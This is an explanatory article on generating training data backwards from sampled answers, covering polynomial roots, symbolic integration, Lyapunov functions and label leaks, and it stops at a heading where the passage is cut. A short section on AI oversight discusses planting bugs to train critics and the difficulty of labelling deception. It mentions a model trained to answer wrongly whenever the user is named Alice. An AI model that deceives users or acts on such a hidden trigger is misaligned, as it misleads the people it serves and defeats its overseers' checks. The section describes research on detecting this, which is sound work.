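# Generating training data backwards from sampled outputs, and its use where no ground truth exists

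## What does it mean to generate training data backwards?

Backward generation makes training data for machine-learning models by starting from an answer and building a question to go with it, rather than the usual approach of starting from a question and looking for the answer. Researchers have used it in mathematics, translation and programming, and lately have used variants of it to train models that check the work of other AI systems.

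Backwards generation produces data for supervised training, the standard way of teaching a model a task by example. A developer collects pairs of an input x and a correct output y, such as a photograph and the name of the animal in it, or an English sentence and its German translation. The model predicts an output from x, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from y, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. After training on enough pairs, the model should do well on inputs outside the collection. If many of the collected outputs are wrong, the model learns the errors, and if nobody can supply the outputs, the developer has no pairs to train on.

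There are two ways to make a training pair (x, y). *Forward generation* samples x and then finds its y by asking a person, running a solver or querying another model. *Backward generation* samples y and then constructs an x for which that y is correct. Lample and Charton (2019) set out both terms in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, where they trained a network to integrate functions. Backward generation suits that task because differentiating a random function always works, while integrating one often fails. The *construction step* is the operation that turns the sampled output into a matching input. A label is *correct by construction* when its correctness follows from how the example was made, so nobody has to judge the result.

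### A small example: the roots of a polynomial

The roots of a polynomial are the values of X at which it equals zero. Suppose a developer wants a network that reads the coefficients and returns the roots. To generate training data forwards, the developer picks random coefficients and runs a root-finding algorithm on them. Exact formulas exist for polynomials up to degree four, but there is no general formula using arithmetic and radicals for higher degrees, so the algorithm has to approximate.

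Going backwards takes only multiplication. From the roots 3, 5 and 7, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, build

2(X² + 1)(X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 7).

The factors 2 and X² + 1 add no real roots, so 3, 5 and 7 are certainly the right answer. As a training input, though, this expression is useless. A network can score perfectly by copying out the numbers that follow the minus signs, and it will have learned nothing about roots. That is a *label leak*: a trace of the construction step that lets a model recover the label without doing the task. Multiplying everything out removes it:

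2X⁵ − 30X⁴ + 144X³ − 240X² + 142X − 210.

The roots no longer appear on the page, but the coefficients still determine them. For example, dividing −210 by 2 gives −105, and 105 is 3 × 5 × 7. A solver who uses that fact is doing algebra that works on any polynomial, whereas copying the roots from the brackets works only on polynomials that are already factored.

Charton (2022), in *Computing the roots of polynomials*, ran this experiment at scale. The program drew three to six numbers between −10 and 10, gave each pair a 50% chance of becoming two complex conjugate roots, and multiplied out the polynomial without ever calling a root-finder. After training on 120 million such examples, a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, predicted every root to within 5% of its true value for 61.3% of fresh polynomials, and at least one root for 97.2%. The fresh polynomials came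 from the same program, so these figures measure how well the network learned that program's polynomials and are much weaker evidence of how it would do on others.

School equations can be generated the same way. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) describes a generator that picks an integer answer, writes it as a trivial equation such as x = 4, and then applies random operations, such as adding a multiple of x to both sides or swapping the sides. Three operations might turn x = 4 into 3x = 12, then 3x + 5 = 17, then 5x + 5 = 17 + 2x. Undoing them in reverse order gives a worked solution, so the intermediate steps are known along with the answer.

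### What the method needs

Backward generation uses a way to sample outputs, a construction step that is easier or more reliable than the task itself, and a way to hide how the input was built. For polynomial factoring, a random number generator produces the factors, multiplication combines them, and expanding the brackets hides them.

Sampling is often harder than it looks, and this was a problem in an early use of the idea in computer vision. In *Analysis-by-Synthesis by Learning to Invert Generative Black Boxes*, Nair, Susskind and Hinton wanted a network that could take a picture of an eye or a face and recover the settings, or code, with which a graphics program would draw it. The code for an eye had eight numbers for properties such as gaze direction and how far the lid was open. Labelling photographs with such codes by hand is difficult, but the program can draw a picture from any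 code, which produces a correctly matched pair.

Most codes produce images that no camera would ever see. A face program with simulated muscles can tense each muscle separately, which people cannot do, so a network trained on purely random codes uses most of its capacity on what Nair and colleagues call "junk" cases. They instead started from a single hand-picked code. At each step, the network predicted codes for real photographs, the algorithm changed those codes slightly at random, the program drew images from the changed codes, and the network trained on the resulting pairs. Each pair was correct even if the network's prediction for the photograph was wrong, because the program had drawn the image from the code it was paired with. On held-out faces, this method gave a reconstruction error of 200, compared with 229 for training on codes drawn at random around the starting point. For eyes,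 the improvement was only about 2%.

Data generated backwards can be biased towards easier problems as well as unrealistic outputs. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (2020) proves, under a common assumption of complexity theory, that for a large class of hard problems, any efficient generator of labelled examples covers only an easier sub-problem.

Hiding the traces takes more thought outside algebra. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a model to break working software and then repair it. Software projects normally keep a record of every past change, so the researchers delete this record before the repair begins to prevent the model from looking up the original code. Researchers can also test for traces directly. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues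 (2024) at OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into code, then trained classifiers to tell altered code from untouched code. Small classifiers struggled, but performance rose smoothly with size. A larger model may therefore detect traces that a smaller one misses.

### What different construction steps guarantee

The phrase "correct by construction" covers guarantees of very different strengths. The strongest comes from constructing the input by exact computation, such as multiplication or differentiation. Barring a programming error, the sampled output is then always a correct answer to that input. But some problems have infinitely many correct answers, and a grader that compares a model's output only with the stored one will mark the others wrong.

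Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, explain how to generate training data with a simulator, using the example of a thrown ball. The scientist samples a throwing angle, and the simulator computes how far the ball goes, with some random tailwind and measurement error. A network then learns from a thousand such throws to infer the angle from the distance. A distance of 13 metres fits a low throw or a high one but nothing in between, so the network has to return a probability distribution over angles instead of a single number. Every training pair is guaranteed to be a true record of what the simulator did, but whether the pairs are informative about real balls depends on the simulator. If no setting of the simulator reproduces the real observations, the inferences can go badly wrong.

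When a trained model generates the inputs, only the output side of each training pair is guaranteed to be genuine. To improve an English-to-German system, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, used a German-to-English system to translate 3.6 million sentences of German news text into English. The English input may be clumsy or wrong, but the German output, which the new system learns to produce, is ordinary published German. The quality of the output seems to matter more than that of the input. On one test set, scores on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 23.6 to 26.0 with the weakest reverse system they tried, and to only 26.6 with a much better one.

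The guarantee that labels are correct is weaker still when a prompted language model writes the text, because the model may not express exactly the facts it was given. Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation*, sampled sets of facts from the database Wikidata and asked a language model to write a text that expressed those facts and no others. They worked backwards because the model could not extract facts from text in the database's own vocabulary. When people checked a sample of 50, about 15% of the facts in the best texts were missing from the intended list, and about 22% of the listed facts were missing from the texts. The existing dataset for the task was much worse, at 70% and 45%.

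Math problems written by a language model have the same weakness. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a solved problem, masks one of its numbers, states the old answer as a given, and has a model rewrite the text to ask for the masked number. The new answer is known in advance, but the wording may allow several answers or reveal the number, so another model call checks for both faults. The usual safeguard is a *round-trip check*, which solves the constructed input forwards and compares the result with the output it came from. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025), which is about planning sequences of decisions, adds a newly written problem to the training data only if the two results match.

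The remaining kind of construction step is deliberate damage to a good answer. The damage determines the label, which records that the altered version is worse and where its flaw is. Developers train judges, discussed below, on pairs made this way. In software, Wei and colleagues can check the label by running a project's tests before and after the damage and keeping only changes that make passing tests fail. This shows that the change introduced a bug, but not that the bug resembles one a programmer would make. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on bugs of its own making got better at repairing machine-written bugs but worse at repairing human ones. Where no tests exist, the label depends on the assumptions that the original was sound and that the change harmed it.

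### Three situations called "no ground truth"

Ground truth is the correct output or verdict for an input, known independently of the model being trained. People say it is missing in three different situations, and what backward generation can do depends on the situation.

Sometimes nobody can produce the answer, but there is a *verifier*, a procedure that can check a proposed one. The 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives sudoku as an everyday example of a task that is much easier to check than to do. A research-level example is finding a Lyapunov function, which proves that a system changing over time, such as a set of orbiting bodies, stays near its equilibrium. Alfarano and colleagues note that there is still no general method for finding one after 130 years, though software can often confirm a candidate. Backward generation is safest in this situation because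 construction supplies the training pairs and the verifier catches the trained model's mistakes on real problems.

In other cases there is no practical verifier, but the construction step can be trusted. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, as *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out, but a person who inserts a false date into a sound essay knows where that error is without checking anything else. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that anyone can check as they stand, such as a coding task that comes with its own tests, from problems that can be checked only with privileged information, such as a competition question with an answer key. Backward generation produces the question and its answer key together. It produces no key for essays the model is later given from other sources, so nobody can directly confirm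 that a model trained this way is right about them.

In the worst case, there is neither a verifier nor a trustworthy construction step. A developer can still produce labeled examples that look just like those from the other two situations, but there is no good reason to believe the labels.

### Why overseers of AI systems lack labels

People who train and supervise AI systems increasingly use other models to check those systems' work. A *reward model* scores answers, and developers use the scores to train another model or to select among its answers. A *judge* is a language model that reads a request and one or more answers and gives a verdict, often with written reasons. A *critic* points out specific errors in an answer. All three need reliably labeled examples of good and bad work, and people have mostly provided those labels.

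People are becoming less able to provide reliable ratings. In McAleese and colleagues' experiments, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent around fifty minutes on each piece of code, yet caught far fewer of the planted bugs than models did. The trained critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. If raters mark faulty answers as flawless, a reward model trained on their ratings learns to score such answers highly. Planting bugs moves this problem from the third situation into the second, because the person who planted a bug can be confident it is there.

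Deception is harder to label because the label is a claim about what a model believes and is trying to achieve, and neither can be inspected the way a failing test can. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that testing such a detector requires examples that can be confidently labeled deceptive or honest, and that the field does not have them. Making examples to order does not obviously help. A model told to deceive may only be playing a role, and a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is named Alice may be acting on reflex, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. In both cases the developer knows exactly how the example was produced but still cannot say whether it is deceptive.

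## How does it work when the input can be computed exactly?

In symbolic integration, the task that gave backward generation its name, a program can calculate the input exactly from the output. In December 2019, Lample and Charton, then at Facebook AI Research, presented a network trained on tens of millions of formulas paired with their integrals. They produced most of the pairs by differentiation.

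Integrating a function f means finding a function F whose derivative F′ equals f. Differentiation follows a short list of rules that cover any formula built from standard functions, so a program can differentiate even very long formulas almost instantly. Integration has no such list, so students learn techniques that may not work on a given problem, and a full description of the Risch algorithm, the main systematic method, takes over 100 pages. Some simple-looking functions, such as exp(x²) and log(log x), have no integral that can be written in terms of standard functions. A developer who samples random functions and tries to integrate them will discard many, and will keep only the ones that existing software can already solve.

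The backward route creates training pairs for integration without computing any integrals. It samples a function F, differentiates it and stores the pair (F′, F). For example, if the sampler draws F = x sin x, the product rule gives F′ = sin x + x cos x. The network then receives sin x + x cos x as its input and x sin x as the correct output.

This pair doesn't help with the integral of x sin x itself, which is sin x − x cos x. The sampler would have to draw that expression by chance. The probability of this falls quickly as integrals get longer. The integral of x³ sin x has 15 operators, so a random sampler will almost never produce it, although integrating x³ sin x is an ordinary textbook problem.

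### Three ways to make the pairs

Lample and Charton drew random formulas with up to 15 operators, built from x, the non-zero integers from −5 to 5, the four arithmetic operations and 15 functions such as exp, log and sin. They then made training pairs in three ways.

The forward generator samples a function and passes it to SymPy, a computer algebra system (software that manipulates formulas exactly). If SymPy finds an integral, the generator keeps the function and its integral as a pair. This produced 20 million pairs, while the backward generator produced 40 million.

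Another 20 million pairs came from a generator based on integration by parts, the rule that

∫Fg = FG − ∫fG,

where f and g are the derivatives of F and G. The program samples F and G and checks whether the dataset already contains the integral of fG. If it does, the rule supplies the integral of Fg. Take F = x and G = −cos x. Then f = 1 and g = sin x, so fG is −cos x, whose integral is −sin x. The rule gives −x cos x + sin x as the integral of x sin x, which is the pair that the backward generator was unlikely to find. Each new pair joins the dataset and can unlock others, and in this way the program reaches functions like x¹⁰ sin x without any integration software.

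### Differential equations

The same approach works for differential equations, which relate an unknown function y of x to its own derivatives. A first-order equation involves only y′, and its general solution contains a free constant c. Lample and Charton start from a solution and look for an equation that it satisfies. Their example is

y = x log(c/x).

Solving for the constant gives c = x e^(y/x). Since c does not change with x, the derivative of the right-hand side must be zero:

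e^(y/x) (1 + y′ − y/x) = 0.

The exponential is never zero, so the program can divide it out. Multiplying by x then leaves

xy′ − y + x = 0,

which becomes the training input, with x log(c/x) as its output. Dividing out the exponential shortens the equation and also removes a label leak, because e^(y/x) is left over from solving for c and would point a network towards the answer.

The program must be able to solve the solution's formula for c, so Lample and Charton let c appear only once in it. Solutions to second-order equations, which also involve the derivative of y′, have two constants, which the program eliminates one at a time. The second elimination failed about half the time, and the program skipped those cases. Lample and Charton made 40 million pairs for each type of equation.

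### Training and first results

The network was a standard six-layer transformer that treated integration as translation from one string of symbols to another. It wrote each answer one symbol at a time, using beam search, a procedure that keeps several of the most probable partial answers and extends them in parallel. With a beam size of 50, meaning that it keeps 50 partial answers, the network returns 50 candidate integrals. A program differentiates each candidate and compares the result with the original function, and the problem counts as solved if any of them matches.

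For differential equations, the program checks a candidate solution by substituting it into the equation, which allows for multiple correct answers. For the equation above, the network might return cx − x log x instead of x log(c/x). Both describe the same family of solutions, so both pass.

On held-out problems from the same generators, the network solved 96.2% to 99.7% of integrals, 94.0% of first-order equations and 81.2% of second-order ones with a beam size of 50. The extra candidates mattered a great deal for second-order equations, where the network's single best answer was right only 43.0% of the time.

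The result that attracted the most attention compared the network with commercial software on 500 integrals from the backward generator. The network solved 99.6%, Mathematica 84.0% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%. Lample and Charton calculated that Mathematica would have reached at most 86.2% even if it had solved every problem on which it ran out of time.

One integral that defeated Mathematica was

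(16x³ − 42x² + 2x) / √(−16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1).

The answer is the inverse sine of 4x⁴ − 14x³ + x². The numerator is the derivative of that polynomial, and the expression under the root is 1 minus the polynomial's square, multiplied out. Mathematica solved the integral once the square was left unexpanded. The network had been trained on millions of derivatives with their structure hidden in this way, so the problem suited it unusually well.

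### What happened on problems from another generator

Lample and Charton also ran an *out-of-distribution test*, meaning a test on examples produced differently from the training examples. They trained networks on different combinations of the data and tested each one on all three kinds of problem. These are the percentages solved with a beam size of 50:

| Training data | Forward problems | Backward problems | By-parts problems |
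|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by-parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The backward-trained network solved nearly all backward problems but failed on almost three quarters of forward ones. Every label in its training data was correct, so the failures came from the selection of problems in the data. This difficulty affects backward generation well beyond integration.

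Length accounts for much of the gap. Differentiation usually makes a formula longer, so backward inputs average 70 tokens (symbols or digits) and their outputs only 21. Forward inputs average 19 tokens and their outputs 50. A network trained on backward pairs learns that integrals are shorter than the functions they come from, so it fails on problems such as x⁵ sin x, where the integral is much longer. Lample and Charton did not vary length on its own, so other differences may also contribute. But the by-parts results fit the length explanation, because by-parts inputs are about as short as forward ones and the forward-trained network did far better on them than the backward-trained network did.

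Mixing the data largely fixed the problem. Adding by-parts pairs to the backward data raised the score on forward problems from 27.5% to 56.1%, and also adding forward pairs raised it to 94.3%. But the larger gain came from the forward pairs, which only a working solver could provide. For a task with no general solver, such as finding Lyapunov functions, a developer has little forward data to add. The 94.3% was also measured on problems from a generator that had contributed to the training set, so it doesn't measure how well the network would do on problems from a new source.

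### Did the network really outperform Mathematica?

Within weeks, Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, called the work impressive but the comparison with Mathematica "very much overstated". Lample and Charton took all 500 test integrals from the backward generator because forward problems are by definition ones that a computer algebra system can solve. But this meant the test covered only very long functions with much shorter integrals. Davis doubted that the makers of Mathematica had ever considered such functions a priority.

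Later results support the objection. In *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (2021), Kubota, Tokuoka and colleagues tested Mathematica on 2,425 functions they had built by multiplying elementary functions together. Mathematica solved 98.3% of them, and their best single network solved 98.8%. SymPy's scores vary even more between test sets. It solved only 30% of Lample and Charton's backward problems, but 99.3% of the 300 test integrals in *Func-JEPA* (2026), where a newer learned integrator solved 91.7%. Seven years of improvements to SymPy may explain part of that difference, but hardly all of it.

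Davis also listed problems that the test left out. The function sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)) always equals 1, so its integral is x. The backward and by-parts generators cannot produce such an input, and the forward generator would do so only by an extraordinary coincidence. Charton confirmed to Davis that the system did not simplify its inputs first and so could not have solved problems like this. Davis thought this would be easy to fix by adding a simplifier and training on deliberately complicated versions of simple formulas. The network also could not use special functions, which are named functions outside the usual set, although Mathematica searches for answers that contain them. The network's training data had no letters standing for unknown constants, so Davis considered it "essentially certain" to fail on 1/(x² + a²), a routine exercise for calculus students.

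Davis also objected that there might be a label leak. The derivative of a nested function f(g(h(x))) is a product of three factors, and a given program will probably always write them in the same order. If so, the network may have used the order to work out how the pieces fit together, and might do worse if the factors were rearranged. Davis had no evidence that this happened, but noted that nobody had checked.

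The network gives an answer for every input, even the many functions that have no elementary integral, so some of its answers are wrong, whereas Mathematica usually returns nothing when it fails. Differentiating the network's answer and comparing the result with the input exposes most errors. But it can be hard to decide whether two very large formulas are equal, and the check relies on the conventional software that the network is said to outperform.

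Lample and Charton's mixing experiment addresses only part of this. It shows that a network can handle both long integrands with short integrals and short integrands with long ones if its training data contains both. It does not affect the comparison with Mathematica, which used only backward problems. It also does not cover unsimplified inputs, special functions, the order of factors, or sums in which one term resembles a forward problem and the other a backward problem. Davis pointed out that the data lacked such sums.

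### Failures on simple problems

Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, tested the published network that Lample and Charton had trained on all three kinds of data, so any weaknesses they found were ones that mixing the data had not fixed. They began with elementary functions, choosing the coefficients k₁ and k₂ at random up to 100, a range that the training data covered well. They then tested sums of functions that the network could integrate separately. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the network failed, by the number of candidate answers they checked.

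| Problem | Best answer only | Top 10 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ ln(k₂x) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| k₁ cos(k₂x) | 28.2 | 20.7 | 10.6 |
| k₁ exp(k₂x) | 30.3 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| k₁x⁴² | 45.5 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| Sum of two solved powers of x | 84.9 | 72.4 | 70.8 |
| Sum of four solved validation problems | 79.2 | 69.0 | 52.5 |

The network integrated 30 cos(39x) correctly but not 17 cos(83x), for which it gave sin(83x)/17 instead of 17 sin(83x)/83. It never failed to integrate k₁ ln(k₂x), which requires only copying the coefficients into a template. Integrating the cosine requires dividing one coefficient by the other, which the network had learned imperfectly.

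The failures on sums are more surprising, because the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. The network could integrate x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately, yet for x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴ it returned x²⁰⁵/205. Welleck and colleagues kept the sums of validation problems within the lengths found in training, so length alone does not explain those failures. Length did matter elsewhere, where the network's best answer failed on 1.6% of formulas with up to 15 operators, the training range, and on 59.2% of formulas with 35.

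The network sometimes failed to integrate even a constant. The integral of −104 is −104x, but the network returned x² + 2x − (x + 25)², which simplifies to −48x − 625.

A more thorough search would not have fixed most of this. When the network failed on the exponential problems even with 500 candidates, it assigned its top, wrong answer an average probability of about 0.94, and the 500 candidates together accounted for over 99% of the total probability. Checking more candidates also takes longer. For 3,000 sums of powers, it took about five minutes with one candidate each and over two hours with 50.

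Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues (2019), in a later update to *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?*, compared Lample and Charton's test problems with the training data, ignoring differences in numbers and signs. By that measure, 25% of backward test problems, 65% of forward ones and 76% of by-parts ones also appeared in the training set, so high scores on these tests may partly reflect memory. But Welleck and colleagues showed that changing only the numbers often makes the network fail, so a near-duplicate in the training set does not guarantee a correct answer. The overlap also cannot explain the backward-trained network's low score of 27.5% on forward problems.

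### Later work

Some researchers responded by building better generators. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (Barket, England and Gerhard, 2023) starts with a fraction whose numerator has unknown coefficients. The Risch algorithm gives conditions under which such a fraction has an elementary integral, and the program chooses coefficients that meet those conditions. Every resulting function is integrable, and the developer can control the lengths and avoid near-duplicates. Among other limits, the method could not handle some nested functions, so *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* (2024) introduced another generator. By 2025, *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* could draw on six generators. The networks in that line of work choose which of a computer algebra system's own methods to apply. A bad choice may waste time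 or give an untidy result, but exact software still computes the integral.

In *AlphaIntegrator*, Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev (2024) also left the calculation to exact software. Their small transformer proposes the next step, such as a substitution, and a symbolic engine carries it out. They trained it forwards, on SymPy's worked solutions to random functions, and it solved 87.3% of test problems, compared with SymPy's 83.3%. On k₁ cos(k₂x) it had no failures when they allowed five candidates per step. Their coefficients went only up to 50, so the comparison with the older network is not exact, but the transformer probably did better because it no longer had to do the division itself.

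The 2019 scores are now mainly of historical interest, as a comparison between a small specialised network and the Mathematica of its day. General-purpose language models soon became capable integrators too. *LADDER* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1, a model long since superseded, scored 80% on the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest in which 73% was enough to qualify. The method of making data is still in use. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), a language model proposes a function together with its integral, and the pair can enter the training data only if it passes an exact check by SymPy. *FISolver* (2026) applies backward generation to quantities that stay constant as a system changes, such as the energy of a frictionless pendulum. Its generator starts from the constant quantity and derives equations of motion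 that preserve it, though its developers still mix in forward examples.

The evaluation problem also persists. In *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026) found that researchers still had no agreed benchmark for symbolic integration, even though there is a public collection of more than 72,000 integration problems. They accept that developers will train on synthetic data, but they want testing on real problems to become standard.

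Their survey also covers a case where the training pairs are exact but answers to new problems are hard to check. A Gröbner basis is a more convenient set of polynomials that can replace a given set without changing its solutions, and computing one can be extremely slow. Researchers have generated training pairs by sampling a Gröbner basis and scrambling it into a more complicated set, so the answer is certain for every training example. Shafiq and colleagues point out that, on a new problem, it is easy to check that the network's output is a Gröbner basis but hard to check that it is the basis for the given polynomials.

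## Can it teach a model to solve problems that have no general method?

Backward generation has taught models to solve some instances of problems that have no general method. The clearest case is finding Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system is stable. In October 2024, Alfarano and colleagues sampled random Lyapunov functions, built a system to fit each one, and trained transformers on the resulting pairs. Their best models found Lyapunov functions for 10% to 13% of the random systems they were tested on.

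### What a Lyapunov function certifies

The state of a system is a list of numbers, such as the position and speed of a weight on a spring. A rule f gives the rate at which each number changes. At an equilibrium all the rates are zero, and by convention the equilibrium being studied is the state where every number is zero. The system is stable if, for any distance from the equilibrium, however small, it stays within that distance whenever it starts close enough.

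A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state and meets these conditions:

- V is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else.
- V grows without limit as the state moves away from the equilibrium.
- ∇V · f ≤ 0 everywhere.

The gradient ∇V lists how steeply V rises as each number in the state increases, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the system runs. V is like height in a bowl with the equilibrium at the bottom, and a system that never moves uphill cannot climb out. For a weight on a spring with friction, the total energy is a Lyapunov function.

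Aleksandr Lyapunov proved in 1892 that any system with such a function is stable. Later mathematicians proved that large classes of stable systems must have one, but their proofs give no way of finding it.

Forward generation works badly here. Most random systems are unstable and so have no Lyapunov function. For stable ones, the main tool is a sum-of-squares solver, which searches for a V that is a sum of squared polynomials, because such a V is never negative. These solvers handle only small polynomial systems, and some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function. Alfarano and colleagues used 4,620 hours of processor time to make 100,000 forward examples with a solver and 210 hours to make a million backward ones, so each forward example took about 220 times as long.

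### Building a system around its Lyapunov function

The construction is easiest to follow with a state of two numbers, x and y.

1. Sample V. The generator adds a function whose only minimum is at the equilibrium to another that is never negative. Suppose the result is V = x² + 2y².
2. Compute −∇V, the direction in which V falls fastest. Here it is (−2x, −4y).
3. Multiply each entry by the square of a random function. If the functions are x and 1, the result is (−2x³, −4y). Squares are never negative, so V still cannot increase.
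4. Add some motion at right angles to the gradient, which leaves V unchanged. Swapping the entries of ∇V and changing one sign gives (4y, −2x). Multiplying by another random function, say 3x, gives (12xy, −6x²).
5. Add the two parts together and simplify.

The finished system is

x′ = 12xy − 2x³
y′ = −6x² − 4y,

where x′ and y′ are the rates of change. The network receives these equations as its input, and the stored output is x² + 2y². To check the pair, multiply each rate by the matching entry of the gradient and add:

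2x(12xy − 2x³) + 4y(−6x² − 4y) = −4x⁴ − 16y².

The terms 24x²y and −24x²y, which came from the sideways motion, cancel. The rest is never positive, so V is a Lyapunov function. The simpler guess x² + y² is not one, because it rises at a rate of 8 at x = 2, y = 3.

Stopping after the second step would also produce correct pairs, but the task would be much easier. The network's input would be only −2x and −4y, and it could recover V by integrating them and changing the sign. Steps 3 and 4 prevent this and widen the range of systems. Any rule that never increases V is the sum of a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it, so in principle the construction can produce a very large set of systems.

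Step 4 could easily introduce a label leak. A standard way of finding directions at right angles to the gradient scales them to length 1 by dividing by the length of the gradient. In the example, that would leave √(4x² + 16y²) in the equations. A network could read 2x and 4y from the square root and integrate them to get V. Swapping entries avoids the division. A subtler leak is possible in polynomial systems, where squaring a random function doubles its degree. The highest powers in the equations might then reveal which terms came from step 3, so Alfarano and colleagues gave the functions to be squared smaller coefficients and at most half the maximum degree of the others.

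They built up to five different systems around each V because they thought seeing several systems with the same V would help the network learn which parts of the equations matter. With the training set kept the same size, the score on solver-made systems rose from 58% with one system per V to 73% with up to five and 76% with up to 25. It fell to 68% with up to 100, perhaps because the training set then contained too few different Lyapunov functions.

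### A few forward examples

A transformer trained on a million polynomial systems generated backwards solved 99% of held-out systems from the same generator with its single best answer. When tested out of distribution on systems that a sum-of-squares solver had solved, it reached 73% with 50 candidate answers per system. By comparison, the integration network trained only on backward data solved 27.5% of forward problems. A transformer that had only learned to run the generator in reverse would have failed on nearly all of the systems from the solver test.

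The same transformer scored only 35% on another forward test, in which it had to find barrier functions. A barrier function meets a weaker condition than a Lyapunov function, since it may be zero away from the equilibrium. Alfarano and colleagues then added small numbers of solver-made examples to the million backward examples. The table gives the percentage of test systems solved.

| Forward examples added | Lyapunov test | Barrier test |
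|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 35 |
| 30 barrier | 75 | 61 |
| 300 barrier | 83 | 89 |
| 30,000 barrier | 89 | 95 |
| 1,000 Lyapunov | 83 | 37 |
| 10,000 Lyapunov | 86 | 38 |

Adding 300 barrier examples, 0.03% of the training set, raised the barrier score from 35% to 89%. It also raised the Lyapunov score by ten points, as much as adding a thousand Lyapunov examples did. A solver that handles only an easier, related problem may therefore be useful to a developer.

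The effect is not always so large. *FISolver*, which looks for conserved quantities, was tested on forward-generated problems whose answers often contained dozens of operations, while the answers in its basic backward data contained at most six. Its developers trained a language model on about 2,000 solver-made answers to generate similar ones, then constructed equations around 350,000 of its samples. A network trained on these pairs solved 28.4% of the test. Adding 7,000 forward examples, equal to 2% of the backward set, raised this to 35.4%. The test contained only problems that the solver used to produce it could solve at its strongest setting, so the network did not solve any that were previously out of reach.

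### Results on random systems

Every system in the tests above has a known Lyapunov or barrier function. To look for new ones, Alfarano and colleagues generated random systems and discarded those that a standard calculation could show to be unstable. Between about 20,000 and 65,000 remained in each group. These are the percentages solved:

| Method | Polynomial, 2–3 equations | Polynomial, 2–5 equations | Non-polynomial, 2–3 equations |
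|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-squares solver | 1.1 | 0.7 | – |
| Best earlier AI tool | 4.3 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Transformer, forward barrier data only | 11.7 | 8.0 | – |
| Transformer, backward data plus 300 barrier examples | 11.8 | 10.1 | – |
| Same, with non-polynomial backward data as well | 11.2 | 9.9 | 12.7 |

Nobody knows how many of these systems are stable, so the transformer's score of 10.1% could mean it solves most of the solvable ones or only a few. The earlier AI tools were also at a disadvantage, because their designers built them to prove stability in a limited region, while the test required proof for all states.

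It is less clear how much of the success is due to backward generation. On the smallest systems, a transformer trained on 300,000 forward examples did as well as the mixed one. A smaller transformer trained only on backward data solved 2.3% of the systems with two or three equations and 1.6% of those with up to five. Including barrier examples as 0.1% of its training set raised these rates to 9.2% and 6.4%. So training on backward data alone did not generalize well to random systems, even though it gave a score of 70% on the solver-made Lyapunov test.

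Backward generation still greatly reduced the need for forward examples. The 300,000 barrier examples took 9,670 processor hours, and at that rate 300 would take about ten. Backward generation also supplied training data for systems the solver could not handle, which explains the higher score on larger systems and made it possible to train on non-polynomial ones.

A later comparison casts doubt on the 2024 transformer's margin over conventional solvers. In *SLyM*, Fu, Li and You (2026) gave each method five minutes per system and put all candidates through the same checks. They set the easier task of finding functions that work in a bounded region. On 400 polynomial systems, the transformer solved 81, the Python solver that Alfarano and colleagues wrote as their baseline solved 92, and SOSTOOLS, the established sum-of-squares toolbox, solved 174. The 2024 result therefore seems to depend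 partly on a weak baseline and partly on requiring functions that work everywhere. On 200 non-polynomial systems, which SOSTOOLS cannot handle, the transformer solved 60 and the best other AI tool solved 49.

Fu and colleagues also found that the transformer often proposed functions with the right form but the wrong coefficients, much as the integration network did with sines and cosines. When they kept the terms and recalculated the coefficients by numerical optimisation, its total rose from 141 to 263 out of 600. In their own system, a small language model, trained partly on pairs generated backwards, proposes terms such as x² and xy, and an optimiser fits the coefficients. This method solved 326 of the 600 systems, and 92 of 109 taken from published control research.

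Alfarano and colleagues also compared their transformer with people. They gave 25 first-year master's students, who were taking a course on the subject, 30 minutes to solve three problems each. The students solved 9.3% of the problems, while the transformer solved 84% of the test set the problems came from. The comparison is weak evidence of how the transformer would fare against experienced mathematicians, because the students had only ten minutes per problem and SOSTOOLS could solve every problem in that set.

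### Gröbner bases

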